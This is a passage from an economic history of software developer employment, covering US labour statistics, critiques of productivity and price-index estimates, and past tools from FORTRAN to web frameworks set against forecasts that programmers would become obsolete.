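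The line between software developers and programmers is also blurred at work. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto used O*NET, the Labor Department's database of job requirements, to find which occupations involve the most programming. O*NET rates the importance of programming skill for most occupations, but not for software developers. An estimate based on its list of developers' tasks came out fairly low because the list emphasizes design and meetings with clients. Crane and Soto overrode the estimate after checking how developers describe their own duties, which include a great deal of hands-on coding. They count developers and programmers together, along with several smaller occupations, as "coders".

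For these reasons, the table below combines the two titles for 2003 and 2025. Total employment comes from the 2003 table and from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people by occupation, age, and sex*. Job figures are in thousands.

| Group | 2003 | 2025 | Growth | Share of all jobs, 2003 | Share of all jobs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers or developers | 758 | 2,254 | ×2.97 | 0.55% | 1.38% |
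| Computer programmers | 563 | 381 | ×0.68 | 0.41% | 0.23% |
| Both titles together | 1,321 | 2,635 | ×1.99 | 0.96% | 1.61% |
| All computer occupations except managers | 2,980 | 5,957 | ×2.00 | 2.16% | 3.64% |
| All jobs | 137,736 | 163,493 | ×1.19 | 100% | 100% |

Between 2003 and 2025, the number of developers nearly tripled, but the number of developers and programmers together only doubled. The total for all computer occupations, which is unaffected when people move from one computer title to another, also doubled. Web development could also distort the comparison because it had no category of its own in 2003. According to Beckhusen, nearly half of the category then called network systems and data communications analysts later became web developers. If half of that category is added to the 2003 count, and web developers, web designers and software testers are added to the 2025 count,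 the 2025 count is about 1.9 times the 2003 count. The best estimate is therefore that the number of people paid to write software in the United States roughly doubled, growing 3.2 percent a year while total employment grew 0.8 percent.

Retitling does not account for the whole fall in programmers, and the statistics cannot show how many became developers and how many left the field. In 2025 unemployment was 2.2 percent among programmers, 3.3 percent among developers and 4.3 percent for the whole labour force. If programming had lost almost half its workers to layoffs, more programmers might be expected to be looking for work. But this is only a hint, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, and former programmers who took other work or retired are not counted as unemployed.

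Pay for the two titles has also diverged. The *May 2003 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, from a federal survey of employers, put median pay at $29.49 an hour for programmers and $34.87 for software engineers who worked on applications, a gap of 18 percent. In May 2025 the median developer earned $135,980 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the median programmer $100,390, according to Wagedex's *Software developers*, which republishes the bureau's data, a gap of 35 percent. Consumer prices rose about 75 percent in between, so real pay rose roughly 7 percent for developers and fell by about as much for programmers. One possible reason is that the better-paid programmers moved to the developer title and left the lower-paid ones behind. If so, the median for each title changed more than individual workers' pay did.

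The bureau projects that this split will continue, with employment of developers and testers growing 10 percent between 2025 and 2035 and employment of programmers falling 7.3 percent.

### How many developers there are depends on who is asked

The household survey's 2.25 million developers in 2025 is the highest of several official figures. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 1,693,800 for 2024, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections, which are based mainly on employer reports. Data USA's *Software developers*, which uses federal survey data, gives 2,019,249, also for 2024.

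In a household survey, one member of the household describes everyone's job in a few words and a clerk assigns a code. In an employer survey, employers classify their own staff, and may list someone who calls herself a software engineer as a systems analyst. Employer surveys also miss self-employed people. In 2003, the household survey counted 563,000 programmers and the employer survey 431,640. Counts from different surveys should therefore never be combined in one series. Even within a single source, a change of codes can look like a hiring boom. Data USA's figures show the number of developers rising 76 percent between 2018 and 2024, from 1.15 million. But FRED's household series already had 1.6 million full-time developers in 2018, so much of that rise is probably due to reclassification.

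In the household survey, a category that makes up 1.4 percent of workers is represented by only several hundred people in any month, so chance can move the estimate by something like 100,000 in either direction. The survey collected no data in October 2025 because of the federal government shutdown, so the 2025 averages cover eleven months. Its results have also drifted from payroll data. Crane and Soto report that total employment grew 0.3 percent in the household survey and 1.2 percent in the payroll survey between March 2023 and March 2024. To correct for this, they take only each occupation's share of jobs from the household survey and multiply it by the payroll total.

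Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, reports that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher, at about $148,000. Measured from 2022, the share of employment changed little. Crane and Soto's figures for 2022 show developers at 1.37 percent of employment and programmers at 0.29 percent, or 1.66 percent together. In 2025 the combined share was 1.61 percent, or 1.66 percent if testers are counted as developers. Both accounts are consistent with strong hiring in 2021 and 2022 and much slower growth after that.

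### Testing Bessen's figures

Bessen's March 2026 report contains the most direct estimate from official data of how software output and developer productivity have changed together. It estimates that real software output grew about 9.3 percent a year. Output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, but Bessen calls this acceleration "only suggestive" because the later period is so short. The number of developers has risen by more than 400,000 since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, reaching 2.5 million in February 2026.

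The growth rates can be checked against the number of developers. At 9.3 percent a year for 22 years, output multiplies by about 7.1. Output per developer, growing 3.9 percent a year for 19 years and 6 percent a year for three, multiplies by about 2.5. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the number of developers rose by a factor of about 2.9. That matches the survey's count of software developers alone, which rose by a factor of 2.97, but not the count that includes programmers, which doubled.

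Bessen's series almost certainly leaves out computer programmers, and its record of 2.5 million is further evidence of this. The *Data* page of TPRI, the Boston University research initiative that published the report, lists the employment file as "swcps_monthly", which suggests the Current Population Survey. In that survey, programmers and developers together averaged 2.64 million in 2025, so a series that included both would not have set a record at 2.5 million a few months later.

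Bessen acknowledges the decline of the programmer title, but comparing the number of developers alone with total software output creates a problem because that output includes code written by programmers. Programmers made up 43 percent of the two occupations combined in 2003 and 14 percent in 2025. Leaving them out makes headcount growth look faster than it was and productivity growth look slower. If output grew by a factor of 7.1 while the combined workforce doubled, output per worker grew by a factor of about 3.5, or 5.9 percent a year, rather than 2.5, or 4.2 percent a year. Job growth is then smaller relative to productivity growth, which lowers the price elasticity inferred from the two rates.

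The monthly record of 2.5 million, for February 2026, is 11 percent above the 2025 average. Part of the difference may be real hiring, but a single month's figure has a large sampling error, and the survey introduces new population estimates every January, which can shift the level of every occupation at once. The gain of more than 400,000 since ChatGPT's release also compares individual months, and the steadier annual shares for 2022 and 2025 suggest a smaller gain.

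The apparent speed-up in productivity is also uncertain. The difference between 3.9 and 6.0 percent a year adds up to about 6 percent over three years, so an error of that size in the price index or the headcount, accumulated between 2022 and 2025, would produce the whole acceleration. If the household survey missed some of the job growth after 2022, as its divergence from payroll records suggests, then output per developer grew more slowly than Bessen's series shows. Adding programmers to the headcount, however, would raise productivity growth, because full-time employment in that occupation fell from 422,000 in 2022 to 352,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time* series. Studies of individual companies and developers are better evidence than these totals that AI tools raise productivity, and Bessen also relies on them.

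### How statisticians put a price on software

Bessen's output and productivity figures depend on a price index that nobody can observe directly. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis divides software investment into packaged software, sold in the same form to many customers; custom software, written by a contractor for one client; and in-house software, written by a company's own staff. Each type presents a different measurement problem.

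Packaged software is the easiest kind to measure because it has a price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the prices of particular products each month for its producer price index. This works until the seller replaces a product with a new version. For example, an accounting package might cost $100 and its successor $110, but the successor also prepares tax returns. If statisticians value the new feature at $15, the equivalent of the old package now costs $95, and the index falls 5 percent. If they ignore the feature, it rises 10 percent. To value features, they can ask producers what the improvement cost, or use a hedonic regression, a statistical model that estimates from many products how much each characteristic adds to the price. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has lowered the packaged software index further because comparisons of matching products tend to miss some of the improvement.

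Subscriptions make it harder to adjust software prices for quality. Subscribers get new features continuously, usually without any change in version or price, so statisticians have no obvious moment to make the adjustment. Free software creates a different problem, because an open-source program used by thousands of companies has no sales and so adds nothing directly to measured software output.

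In-house software has no market price. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count software as investment in 1999, it valued in-house software at what it cost to produce and based the price index on developers' pay and other costs. For custom software, it used a weighted average of the in-house index (three-quarters) and the packaged software index (one-quarter). The bureau has since revised its methods, but without a market price, the index still has to come from the cost of inputs, the price of some other kind of software, or an assumption about productivity.

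For example, a bank employs 100 developers at $150,000 each and spends $15 million. The next year it employs 110 at $156,000 each and spends $17.16 million. The wage has risen 4 percent, so a wage-based price index also rises 4 percent, and measured real output rises 10 percent to $16.5 million. The number of developers has also risen 10 percent, so measured output per developer is unchanged. It would still be unchanged if a new tool had let each developer deliver twice as many features.

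If spending on in-house software is wages plus a fixed percentage for overheads, and the price index is the wage, measured output per developer never changes. If statisticians subtract 2 percent a year from the index to allow for better tools, measured productivity grows 2 percent a year because they have assumed it does. The mixed index for custom software, which is three-quarters developers' wages and one-quarter packaged software prices, works in a similar way. If wages rise 3 percent and packaged software prices fall 6 percent, the index rises 0.75 percent (2.25 minus 1.5). Measured productivity in custom work then rises 2.25 percent, regardless of how much contractors' actual productivity changed.

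Most developers don't work on packaged software, and a large part of the profession does custom or in-house work, for which the price index is weakest. Crane and Soto find that nearly a third of coders work in computer systems design and related services, an industry made up largely of contractors who write software for clients. Only about 1 percent work for software publishers. The true share at publishers is probably higher, because people who answer household surveys are vague about their employer's industry, and many developers at internet companies also work on products for sale.

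Official productivity figures look very different for software publishers, where the packaged index applies. In FRED's *Labor Productivity for Information* series, their output per hour rises from 3.7 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, a 27-fold increase, or nearly 12 percent a year. FRED's *Output per Worker for Information* shows their output per worker rising 60.9 percent in 1988 and 43.6 percent in 1989. Publishers sold far more copies of programs they had already written, at falling prices, and the statistics count each copy as output, so these gains don't show that programmers wrote code that much faster. Growth in output per developer across the whole economy averages gains like these with others that depend partly on assumptions, so it doesn't measure how much faster developers work.

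Productivity and employment can also rise together, as they did among publishers in the official figures. Publishers' employment, indexed to 100 in 2017, rose from 132.7 in 2020 to 171.8 in 2023, then fell to 169.8 in 2024, according to FRED's *Employment for Information*.

### Other price indexes and software's share of the economy

Bessen cites two other studies as finding comparable falls in price. In a Federal Reserve paper on the prices of information technology and the services built on it, the economists David Byrne and Carol Corrado collected evidence on what buyers pay for technology, including cloud services. Their research indexes fall faster than the official ones. Fleming (2024), in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, looks at how companies produce software themselves. In Fleming's account, business software was once mainly accounting, personnel and office programs, but companies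 now have whole units of developers, cloud engineers and data scientists who build systems for customers' phones as well as for the back office. These units combine their own labour with rented computing, open-source components and software bought at home and abroad.

Indexes based on market prices use real transactions, but these are scarcest for custom and in-house software, where most of the uncertainty lies. Indexes based on companies' own production cover that software, but they require an estimate of how productive developers are. If spending is then divided by such an index to measure developers' productivity, the result partly reflects the original estimate. Agreement between the indexes makes it more likely that software prices really fell, but it is weaker evidence for any exact rate of decline.

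Fleming's description also shows that output per developer can include work by people who are missing from the headcount. If American companies buy some of their software or programming from abroad, a measure of American software may include that spending even though no American developer wrote the code. Cloud engineers and open-source volunteers also contribute to output without appearing in the headcount. A company that replaces ten developers' work with a rented cloud service will seem to have more productive developers.

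If prices fell two percentage points a year faster than Bessen's index shows, output grew about 11 percent a year and output per developer about 6 percent. If they fell two points a year more slowly, output grew about 7 percent and output per developer about 2 percent. The headcount does not depend on the index, so it is more reliable than either output figure, despite its classification problems.

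Price indexes also affect how large software appears in the economy. In the national accounts, software rose from 8.5 percent of real business investment in 2002 to 19.1 percent in 2020, with each year's purchases valued at the prices of a fixed base year. Because software got cheaper relative to buildings and most machinery, this share grew faster than software's share of the money companies actually spent on investment. In current dollars, the measure that matters for jobs in Bessen's model, business investment in software was between 2 and 3 percent of GDP in the mid-2020s.

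### Growth alongside productivity

From 2003 to 2025, the period the official figures cover best, the number of programmers and developers doubled, and output per worker rose whichever plausible price index is used to adjust for price changes.

Bessen also infers that demand was elastic from the fact that output grew faster than output per developer, but the comparison doesn't show this. Output per developer is output divided by the number of developers, so output grows faster than output per developer whenever the number of developers grows, for any reason, including new uses unrelated to lower prices. Bessen's chart is still fair evidence against the view that higher productivity must reduce employment.

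Beckhusen instead attributes the earlier growth to the spread of computers. Annual sales of personal computers rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990, and the share of households with a computer rose from 8 percent in 1984 to 85 percent in 2014. This would be a shift in demand, but the evidence for it, like Bessen's, is that two quantities rose together over several decades in which programming tools were also improving.

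Official data are an unreliable guide to how strongly software purchases respond to price, because statisticians calculate the quantity sold by dividing spending by a price index. Suppose companies spend the same amount on software in two successive years and its true price does not change, but the index wrongly shows a fall of 5 percent. Calculated output then rises by about 5 percent. An economist comparing the changes in price and quantity would estimate an elasticity of about 1, although companies bought the same amount of software in both years.

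## Compilers, packaged software and the personal computer, 1957–1995

Price indexes cannot show how much a new tool lowered the cost of writing a program, but some early computer users kept their own records. The best concern FORTRAN, a programming language IBM released in April 1957 for its 704 computer.

### What FORTRAN saved

Until the mid-1950s almost all programmers wrote in machine language or assembly language, spelling out each step the computer took. A compiler is a program that works out those steps automatically. With FORTRAN's compiler, an engineer could type a formula much as it appears in a textbook and get back working machine instructions.

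John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, proposed it because programs cost so much. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalled that the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and that debugging used between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If salaries were half the budget and debugging took half the machine's time, writing and correcting programs accounted for three quarters of the centre's costs. Backus expected this share to rise as computers got cheaper. Falling hardware prices were therefore one reason IBM built FORTRAN, so cheaper hardware and the compiler are not wholly separate causes of what followed.

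Earlier tools had made programming easier but slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Because a computer cost as much as its staff, the slowdown cost more than the easier programming saved. Backus's team therefore put most of its effort into making compiled programs run about as fast as handwritten ones.

The first published measurement covers a single job. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a developer who took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual, and then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The 704 turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but the developer found and corrected the faulty statement and got the right answer. The developer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. With eight-hour days, that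 is a sixfold saving on the coding, or about twofold if the course is included. The team warned that one job seldom gives a good measure of a system, particularly when the people who built it choose the job.

Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, had better evidence from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that did a lot of contract programming. It had kept careful records of developer and machine time for many jobs in assembly language and many in FORTRAN. The average cost per debugged instruction was about a quarter as high with FORTRAN, and so was the cost of a whole program, since both methods produced programs of about the same length. The ratio is approximate because the two sets of jobs may not have been equally difficult. Backus also reported that the time from start to finish often fell by a factor of ten, but gave no records for this.

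Estimates for later high-level languages are less precise. According to the computing consultant Roger Clarke, commentators in the 1970s thought that developers wrote about as many lines a day in any language, so output rose with the number of machine instructions each line stood for. An average FORTRAN statement stood for seven. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) reports that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. This is a summary of opinion, though it is close to the Service Bureau's figure. All of these numbers cover turning a known procedure into a running program and leave out deciding what the program should do.

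Backus put programming and debugging in assembly language at half to three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem, so a fourfold cut in that part lowered the total by 38 to 56 percent. Because each problem then took only a quarter of the programming work, computer users had to solve four times as many problems to keep the same number of developers busy. That requires a strong response from customers, with a price elasticity of demand between about 1.7 and 2.9.

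There are some signs that use expanded. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions at about 60 sites. People were using it to print weather maps, play chess and prove theorems in geometry, and some of them felt that such programs would have been virtually impossible to write in machine code. This expansion was a response to cheaper programming, because the computer had not changed.

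### Why faster coding speeds up a project by less

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's main operating system in the 1960s, argued that savings on this scale would not recur. He divided the work of making software into essential and accidental (meaning incidental) parts. The essential part is designing the data, the rules and how they interact. The accidental part is expressing that design in a programming language and fitting it to a machine. High-level languages, time-sharing (which let many people use a computer at once and get answers quickly) and the shared tools of the Unix operating system sped up only the accidental part.

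The limit on such tools is a matter of arithmetic. If a share *a* of a project's effort is accidental, and a tool makes that part *k* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ k).

| Accidental share of the work | Speed-up if that work goes five times faster | Speed-up if that work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 |
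| 25% | 1.25 | 1.3 |

Eliminating accidental work can produce a tenfold gain only if that work takes up at least nine tenths of the total time. FORTRAN's first users may have been close to that, because for many scientific problems the general plan took much less work than the coding. Brooks believed that by 1986 conceptual work took most of the time, which would limit the gain to less than twofold.

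Each good tool also reduces the share of work that the next one can speed up. If accidental work takes up 90 percent of a project, a tool that makes it five times faster speeds up the whole project 3.6 times. A second, equally good tool speeds it up by a further factor of 2.1, and a third by 1.3. Brooks therefore expected no single development to bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, though he thought steady effort on many fronts could.

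One weakness of Brooks's argument is that he had no measurements of how developers divided their time and offered the split as a belief. The argument also applies only to tools that leave the design to people. Brooks considered artificial intelligence and rejected it as a source of tenfold gains, partly because the expert systems of the 1980s applied rules that a human expert first had to supply. His calculation does not cover a system that can also work out the design.

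### Forecasts that developers would become obsolete

According to the 1954 proposal for FORTRAN, the system "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", as Backus told an audience in 1978 (*Transcript of Presentation*). His team then spent the summer of 1957 debugging the compiler. In the 1960s the economist Herbert Simon thought it far more likely that "the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng recalling this forecast.

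COBOL, a language for business records that dates from about 1960, uses statements that resemble English, such as ADD OVERTIME TO PAY. According to a 2013 review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine of a book by the historian Nathan Ensmenger, people hoped that managers would be able to understand the programs and replace their skilled developers with cheaper ones. They also hoped that skilled developers would finish large systems on time and in working order. The languages fell short of both hopes, which were hard to reconcile.

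By Beckhusen's count, the number of Americans in computer occupations rose by almost three quarters between 1970 and 1980, when COBOL was the mainstream language of business computing. A manager who can read a COBOL statement about overtime still can't tell from it whether the program handles every union agreement correctly, which is the part of programming Brooks called essential. Zepcevski, in *Complexity & Verification*, a dissertation on the history of programming, argues that FORTRAN and COBOL opened the field to more people, and that programs then became more complex and harder to check. On this account, easier languages created some of the later demand for developers by producing more software to maintain.

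The next group of tools, mainly fourth-generation languages, were meant to let people outside the computer department do programming work. The trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1975) listed the people who might one day write procedures for a computer, from system programmers to department managers and executives. To list overdue accounts in COBOL, a developer has to open the file, read each record, test the date, add up the amounts and lay out the page. In a fourth-generation language, the user asks for accounts more than 90 days overdue, sorted by branch, and the system works out the steps.

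Brooks argued that automatic programming, or generating a program from a description, works well when a few parameters define the problem, many known methods exist for solving it, and clear rules exist for choosing among them. Sorting and simple reports meet these conditions, but ordinary business systems seldom do because they have exceptions and links to other systems.

The best-known forecast of the period was *Application Development Without Programmers*, a book by James Martin, a widely read consultant. Willison (2025) quotes the 1982 preface, in which Martin observed that computers had become cheaper than people. Martin wrote that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most future computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". Taken literally, this came true. In 1990 Americans bought about 13 personal computers for every person who worked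 in a computer occupation, so few of those machines can have had a dedicated developer. But the number of developers still doubled between 1980 and 1990, even as the number per computer collapsed.

Others made the stronger claim that there would be fewer developers. *Want to be a programmer?* (1983), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports a speech by Colin Boswell, president of the New Zealand Computer Society. Boswell said that employers had 38 programming aids to "help get rid of programmers" and were joining packaged systems to avoid hiring them; 26 local bodies already shared one package. He said developers would have to be smarter and there would be fewer of them. The speech also contained evidence against this prediction. The number of New Zealand firms listed as owning a computer rose from 120 in 1980 to 600 in 1982, and computer imports roughly doubled in value.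 At least 480 of the 600 owners had not been on the list two years earlier, so packages were spreading largely among firms that had never employed a developer.

In *Computer Manpower*, written at the National Science Foundation in the early 1980s, Kent Curtis found a shortage of computer professionals in the United States and expected it to last. Unemployment among them was unusually low, employment had grown faster than in any other field he compared, and some people had doubled their salaries by changing jobs. Employers hired graduates of every subject and trained them on the job. Curtis admitted that the data were poor, since nobody agreed on who counted as a computer worker. He attributed the demand to rapid change in information technology and did not mention falling programming costs.

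In the early 1980s, tools that let staff write their own queries and reports harmed few developers, because they took on work that was already waiting to be done. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981) found that companies were letting staff do this work because there were not enough analysts and programmers. EDP Analyzer's *Replacing Old Applications* (1983) described departments with perhaps two years of new work already waiting. This backlog is weaker evidence of unlimited demand than it may appear, because many companies charged their own departments little or nothing for programs, and people ask for a great deal when the price is zero.

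The main hope of the late 1980s was computer-aided software engineering, or CASE. A developer drew diagrams of a company's data and procedures on a screen, and the tool checked them for consistency and, in some products, generated code from them. Supporters expected companies to still need analysts to draw the diagrams, but few people to write code. Brooks had already given reasons to doubt that diagrams could replace programs. Describing one program takes several overlapping diagrams (of the order of its steps, the movement of its data and the links between its parts), and they do not combine into one readable picture. He also noted that developers usually drew flow charts after writing the program.

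The household survey described in the previous section offers limited support for the CASE forecast. Between 1990 and 1996 the number of computer programmers fell by about 6 percent, while the number of systems analysts and computer scientists rose by about 80 percent. Employers may have needed fewer people to turn designs into code, or they may have come to prefer the newer title. Together, the two groups grew by more than a third.

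### One program for many buyers

These tools made programs somewhat cheaper to write, but the personal computer made them much cheaper to buy. Brooks called the growth of a mass market the most profound long-run trend in software engineering and illustrated it by comparing two customers. In 1960, the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program that fitted the company's existing procedures. In 1986, the buyer of a $50,000 office computer could not consider such a program, which would have cost five times as much as the machine, so that buyer took a ready-made package and changed the company's procedures to suit it.

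In the 1950s and 1960s, many studies found that companies would not use standard programs for payroll or stock control because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s packages were in high demand, although the same companies' needs were, if anything, more complicated. Brooks attributed the change to cheaper hardware, which made custom programming look expensive by comparison. He did not think the packages had improved much.

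Brooks pointed out that because copies are nearly free, the developers of a program with *n* customers are in effect *n* times as productive. Monthly magazines for personal computers advertised programs for between a few dollars and a few hundred, about a thousandth or less of the $250,000 price of a custom program. No programming tool of the period reduced labour by nearly as much. Most of the fall in price came from dividing the cost of one program among many buyers.

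The number of buyers depended on the number of machines. Suppose a program takes 50 developer-years to write, at Brooks's round figure of $100,000 a year, and sells for $200. Ignoring selling costs, the publisher has to sell 25,000 copies to recover the $5 million. In 1976, Americans bought about 40,000 personal computers, so the publisher would have had to sell a copy to more than half of that year's buyers. In 1990, with sales close to 20 million, one buyer in 800 would have been enough. If a better tool had halved the cost of writing the program in 1976, the publisher would still have needed almost a third of the year's buyers.

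In Dixit and Stiglitz's model, the number of programs increases when total spending rises or development gets cheaper. The personal computer multiplied the number of possible customers by several hundred in fourteen years, which raised total spending, while the cost of writing a program fell by a much smaller factor. Many programs that were worth writing in 1990 would have lost money in 1976, even with the tools of 1990, because there were too few customers.

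### Spreadsheets and end-user programming

A spreadsheet is a grid in which each cell holds a number, a label or a formula that refers to other cells. Changing one number updates everything that depends on it. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979. Before that, a finance manager who wanted to see a budget at different interest rates had to redo the sums by hand or ask a developer for a program, and might wait two years for it.

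Brooks reported that spreadsheets and simple database programs routinely handled many applications that companies would once have had written in COBOL. Many of their users could not write a conventional program but were, in his words, "adept at solving new problems" with their machines. He thought the most powerful way for many organisations to raise software productivity was to give such people personal computers and general-purpose programs and "turn them loose".

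Spreadsheets let accountants build budget models themselves, which goes further than making developers faster. The work still takes time, but official counts of developers do not include the accountants who do it. In the terms of the earlier theory, accountants have become close substitutes for developers on this kind of task, so developers do not gain however strongly demand for budget models responds to price. The only development work left is writing the spreadsheet program itself, which a small team can do for the whole world.

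FORTRAN had begun the same shift on a smaller scale, since one of Backus's goals was to let engineers and scientists write their own programs. In both cases developers lost some simple, well-defined tasks but kept the systems that many people shared, that had to run reliably every night, or that had to exchange data with other systems.

### Work removed and work created

Packages removed work only where a customer would otherwise have commissioned a program. If all 26 of the New Zealand local bodies would have paid for their own, sharing one package removed the work of writing 25 programs. If only five would have done so, it removed the work of writing four, and the other 21 got a program they would never have ordered. By Brooks's reasoning, most buyers of small computers would never have commissioned a program. The worst-affected developers were probably those who wrote standard business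 programs for medium-sized companies, which could afford to commission software but had needs ordinary enough for a package to meet.

Operating systems removed another kind of work. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recalls that in the early days of the personal computer every manufacturer needed engineers to write drivers, the low-level programs that control disks, printers and modems. Microsoft's Windows supplied many drivers and a standard way to use them, so most developers no longer had to write their own.

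But each new machine also created work. Brooks observed that a successful program outlives the computer it was written for, so someone has to adapt it to new disks, screens and printers. He also observed that people who like a program push it into uses its designers did not foresee and then ask for more functions. Manufactured goods such as cars rarely need such changes after sale, but programs do, so a larger stock of programs requires more maintenance even if customers order nothing new.

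In the US household survey, the combined number of computer programmers and systems analysts doubled between 1984 and 1996, while packages, spreadsheets, fourth-generation languages and CASE tools were spreading. Computer programmers accounted for only about 6 percent of the increase. The survey's categories mix developers with other staff, and many of the new analysts may have spent their time installing and adjusting packages for particular companies. If so, packaged software created jobs as well as destroying them, but the figures do not show how many.

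### Cheaper programs or cheaper machines

O'Reilly is right that software prices fell and programming employment grew, but he overstates the role of better tools in the case of the personal computer. He calls the profession's growth after each new generation of tools "a classic demonstration of elasticity of demand". In his account, software became easier to create, its price fell, and developers could offer solutions that more people were willing to pay for.

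Hardware prices fell far faster than programming costs. Brooks estimated that what a dollar of hardware could do improved a millionfold in 30 years, or about 58 percent a year. He credited high-level languages with a fivefold gain in programming productivity. Even if all the tools of those 30 years had together raised productivity fiftyfold, the gain would have been about 14 percent a year.

Customers pay for programs and machines together, so cheaper machines raise the demand for developers without reducing the labour each program takes. A simplified version of Backus's computer centre employs 100 developers, and each program costs $100 to write and $100 in machine time. The table shows how many developers would have jobs if programming cost a quarter as much, if machine time cost almost nothing, and if both happened.

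| What gets cheaper | Cost of a program with its machine time | Developers if elasticity is 0.5 | Developers if elasticity is 1 | Developers if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Programming only | $125 | 32 | 40 | 51 |
| Machine time only | $100 | 141 | 200 | 283 |
| Both | $25 | 71 | 200 | 566 |

In every column, the tool alone destroys jobs and cheaper hardware alone creates them. With both changes, employment grows whenever the elasticity of demand is above about 0.67. A historian who saw the number of developers double therefore could not conclude that demand was elastic. At an elasticity of 1, jobs double, but the tools add none of the new jobs because cheaper hardware alone would have produced the same number.

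The table leaves out shifts in demand, which further weaken the inference. People bought personal computers for games, word processing and home accounts, which had not been reasons to buy an IBM 704.

O'Reilly may still be right about the elasticity. In the last column, the tools double the number of jobs that cheaper hardware would have created, and nothing in the history of the period rules this out. Finding out which column is right would require a case in which programming became much cheaper while the machines and their uses stayed the same. The 704 sites of 1957 and 1958 came close, but Backus's survey recorded how much they used FORTRAN, not how many developers they employed.

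## The internet boom, the bust and offshoring, 1995–2006

Just before the internet boom, American government economists were asking whether better tools would eliminate developers' jobs. Goodman (1996), in *The software and engineering industries*, an article in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, observed that advanced computer tools reduce the labour needed to design a product. Employment in computer services had grown tenfold since 1972, to 1.0 million in 1995, but growth had recently slowed a great deal. Then companies and the public began using the World Wide Web. According to FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, employment at firms that design software and computer systems for clients doubled between 1995 and 2001. It fell 12 percent in the next two years and passed its old peak in 2007.

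### What the web changed

In the 1980s a software publisher had to copy a program onto disks, box it and persuade shops to stock it. On the web a developer could put a program on one server, and anyone with a browser could use it immediately. Copying software had always been cheap, but the web also made it cheap to reach distant customers and correct mistakes for every user. In Dixit and Stiglitz's model, a larger market makes more programs worth writing. But the web also lets one good program replace several local ones, so it could either increase or reduce the number of programming jobs.

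The web also brought new kinds of product, such as search engines, online auctions and email read in a browser. More developers probably worked on ordinary websites than on any of these. A company can use the same payroll program as its rival, but it needs its own website, with its own catalogue and prices, which somebody has to build and update.

Developers wrote many of these sites in scripting languages such as Perl, PHP and JavaScript. They could change a few lines of text, reload the page and see the result without compiling the program. Web frameworks such as Ruby on Rails (2004) and Django (2005) supplied the parts that most sites share, including code for connecting to a database and handling forms. Much of this software was open source and free.

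No record like the Service Bureau Corporation's shows how much these tools saved, and the saving is hard to define. Unlike FORTRAN, which made an existing job cheaper, PHP appeared in the same year as the boom in websites, so there was hardly any earlier price for a website to compare with. The best-known frameworks came out after the crash, so they cannot have caused the hiring of the late 1990s.

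### Jobs, pay and spending

The table covers the industry that doubled, officially called computer systems design. The job counts come from FRED's *Full-time and part-time employees* and average pay from its *Wage and salary accruals per full-time equivalent employee*. The last two columns show software investment by all American businesses, first in current dollars (FRED's *Private fixed investment*) and then adjusted for price changes (FRED's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*).

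| Year | Jobs in computer systems design | Average pay | Software investment | Quantity of software (2017 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,055,000 | $68,879 | $109 billion | 21.0 |
| 2000 | 1,303,000 | $82,530 | $157 billion | 29.5 |
| 2001 | 1,304,000 | $79,334 | $158 billion | 29.9 |
| 2002 | 1,161,000 | $78,620 | $153 billion | 29.7 |
| 2003 | 1,130,000 | $79,863 | $155 billion | 31.6 |
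| 2006 | 1,287,000 | $90,168 | $190 billion | 41.1 |

Between 2001 and 2003 the industry lost 174,000 jobs, or 13 percent, while software investment fell only 2 percent. In 2004 the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, attributed a good part of this gap to rising productivity and allowed that offshoring may also have contributed. Productivity cannot be the whole explanation, because higher productivity alone does not cut jobs if spending and pay hold steady. The industry's pay hardly changed, so some of the money must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to software publishers, customers' own staff, foreign suppliers or profits. The industry's firms also install hardware and run computer centres, and companies cut their spending on that too, which may explain some of the job losses.

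Levine (2007), in *Programs Funded by the H-1B Visa Education and Training Fee*, a report for the US Congress, found a larger fall across all industries. The number of computer programmers, systems analysts, engineers and scientists dropped 18 percent, from 2.50 million in 2000 to 2.04 million in 2003. This almost certainly overstates the losses, because two thirds of the fall came between 2002 and 2003, when the household survey changed its job categories. Sargent (2004), in *An Overview of Past and Projected Employment Changes*, a Commerce Department analysis, used employer reports and found that a broader group of computer occupations shrank by 5.0 percent between 2000 and 2002.

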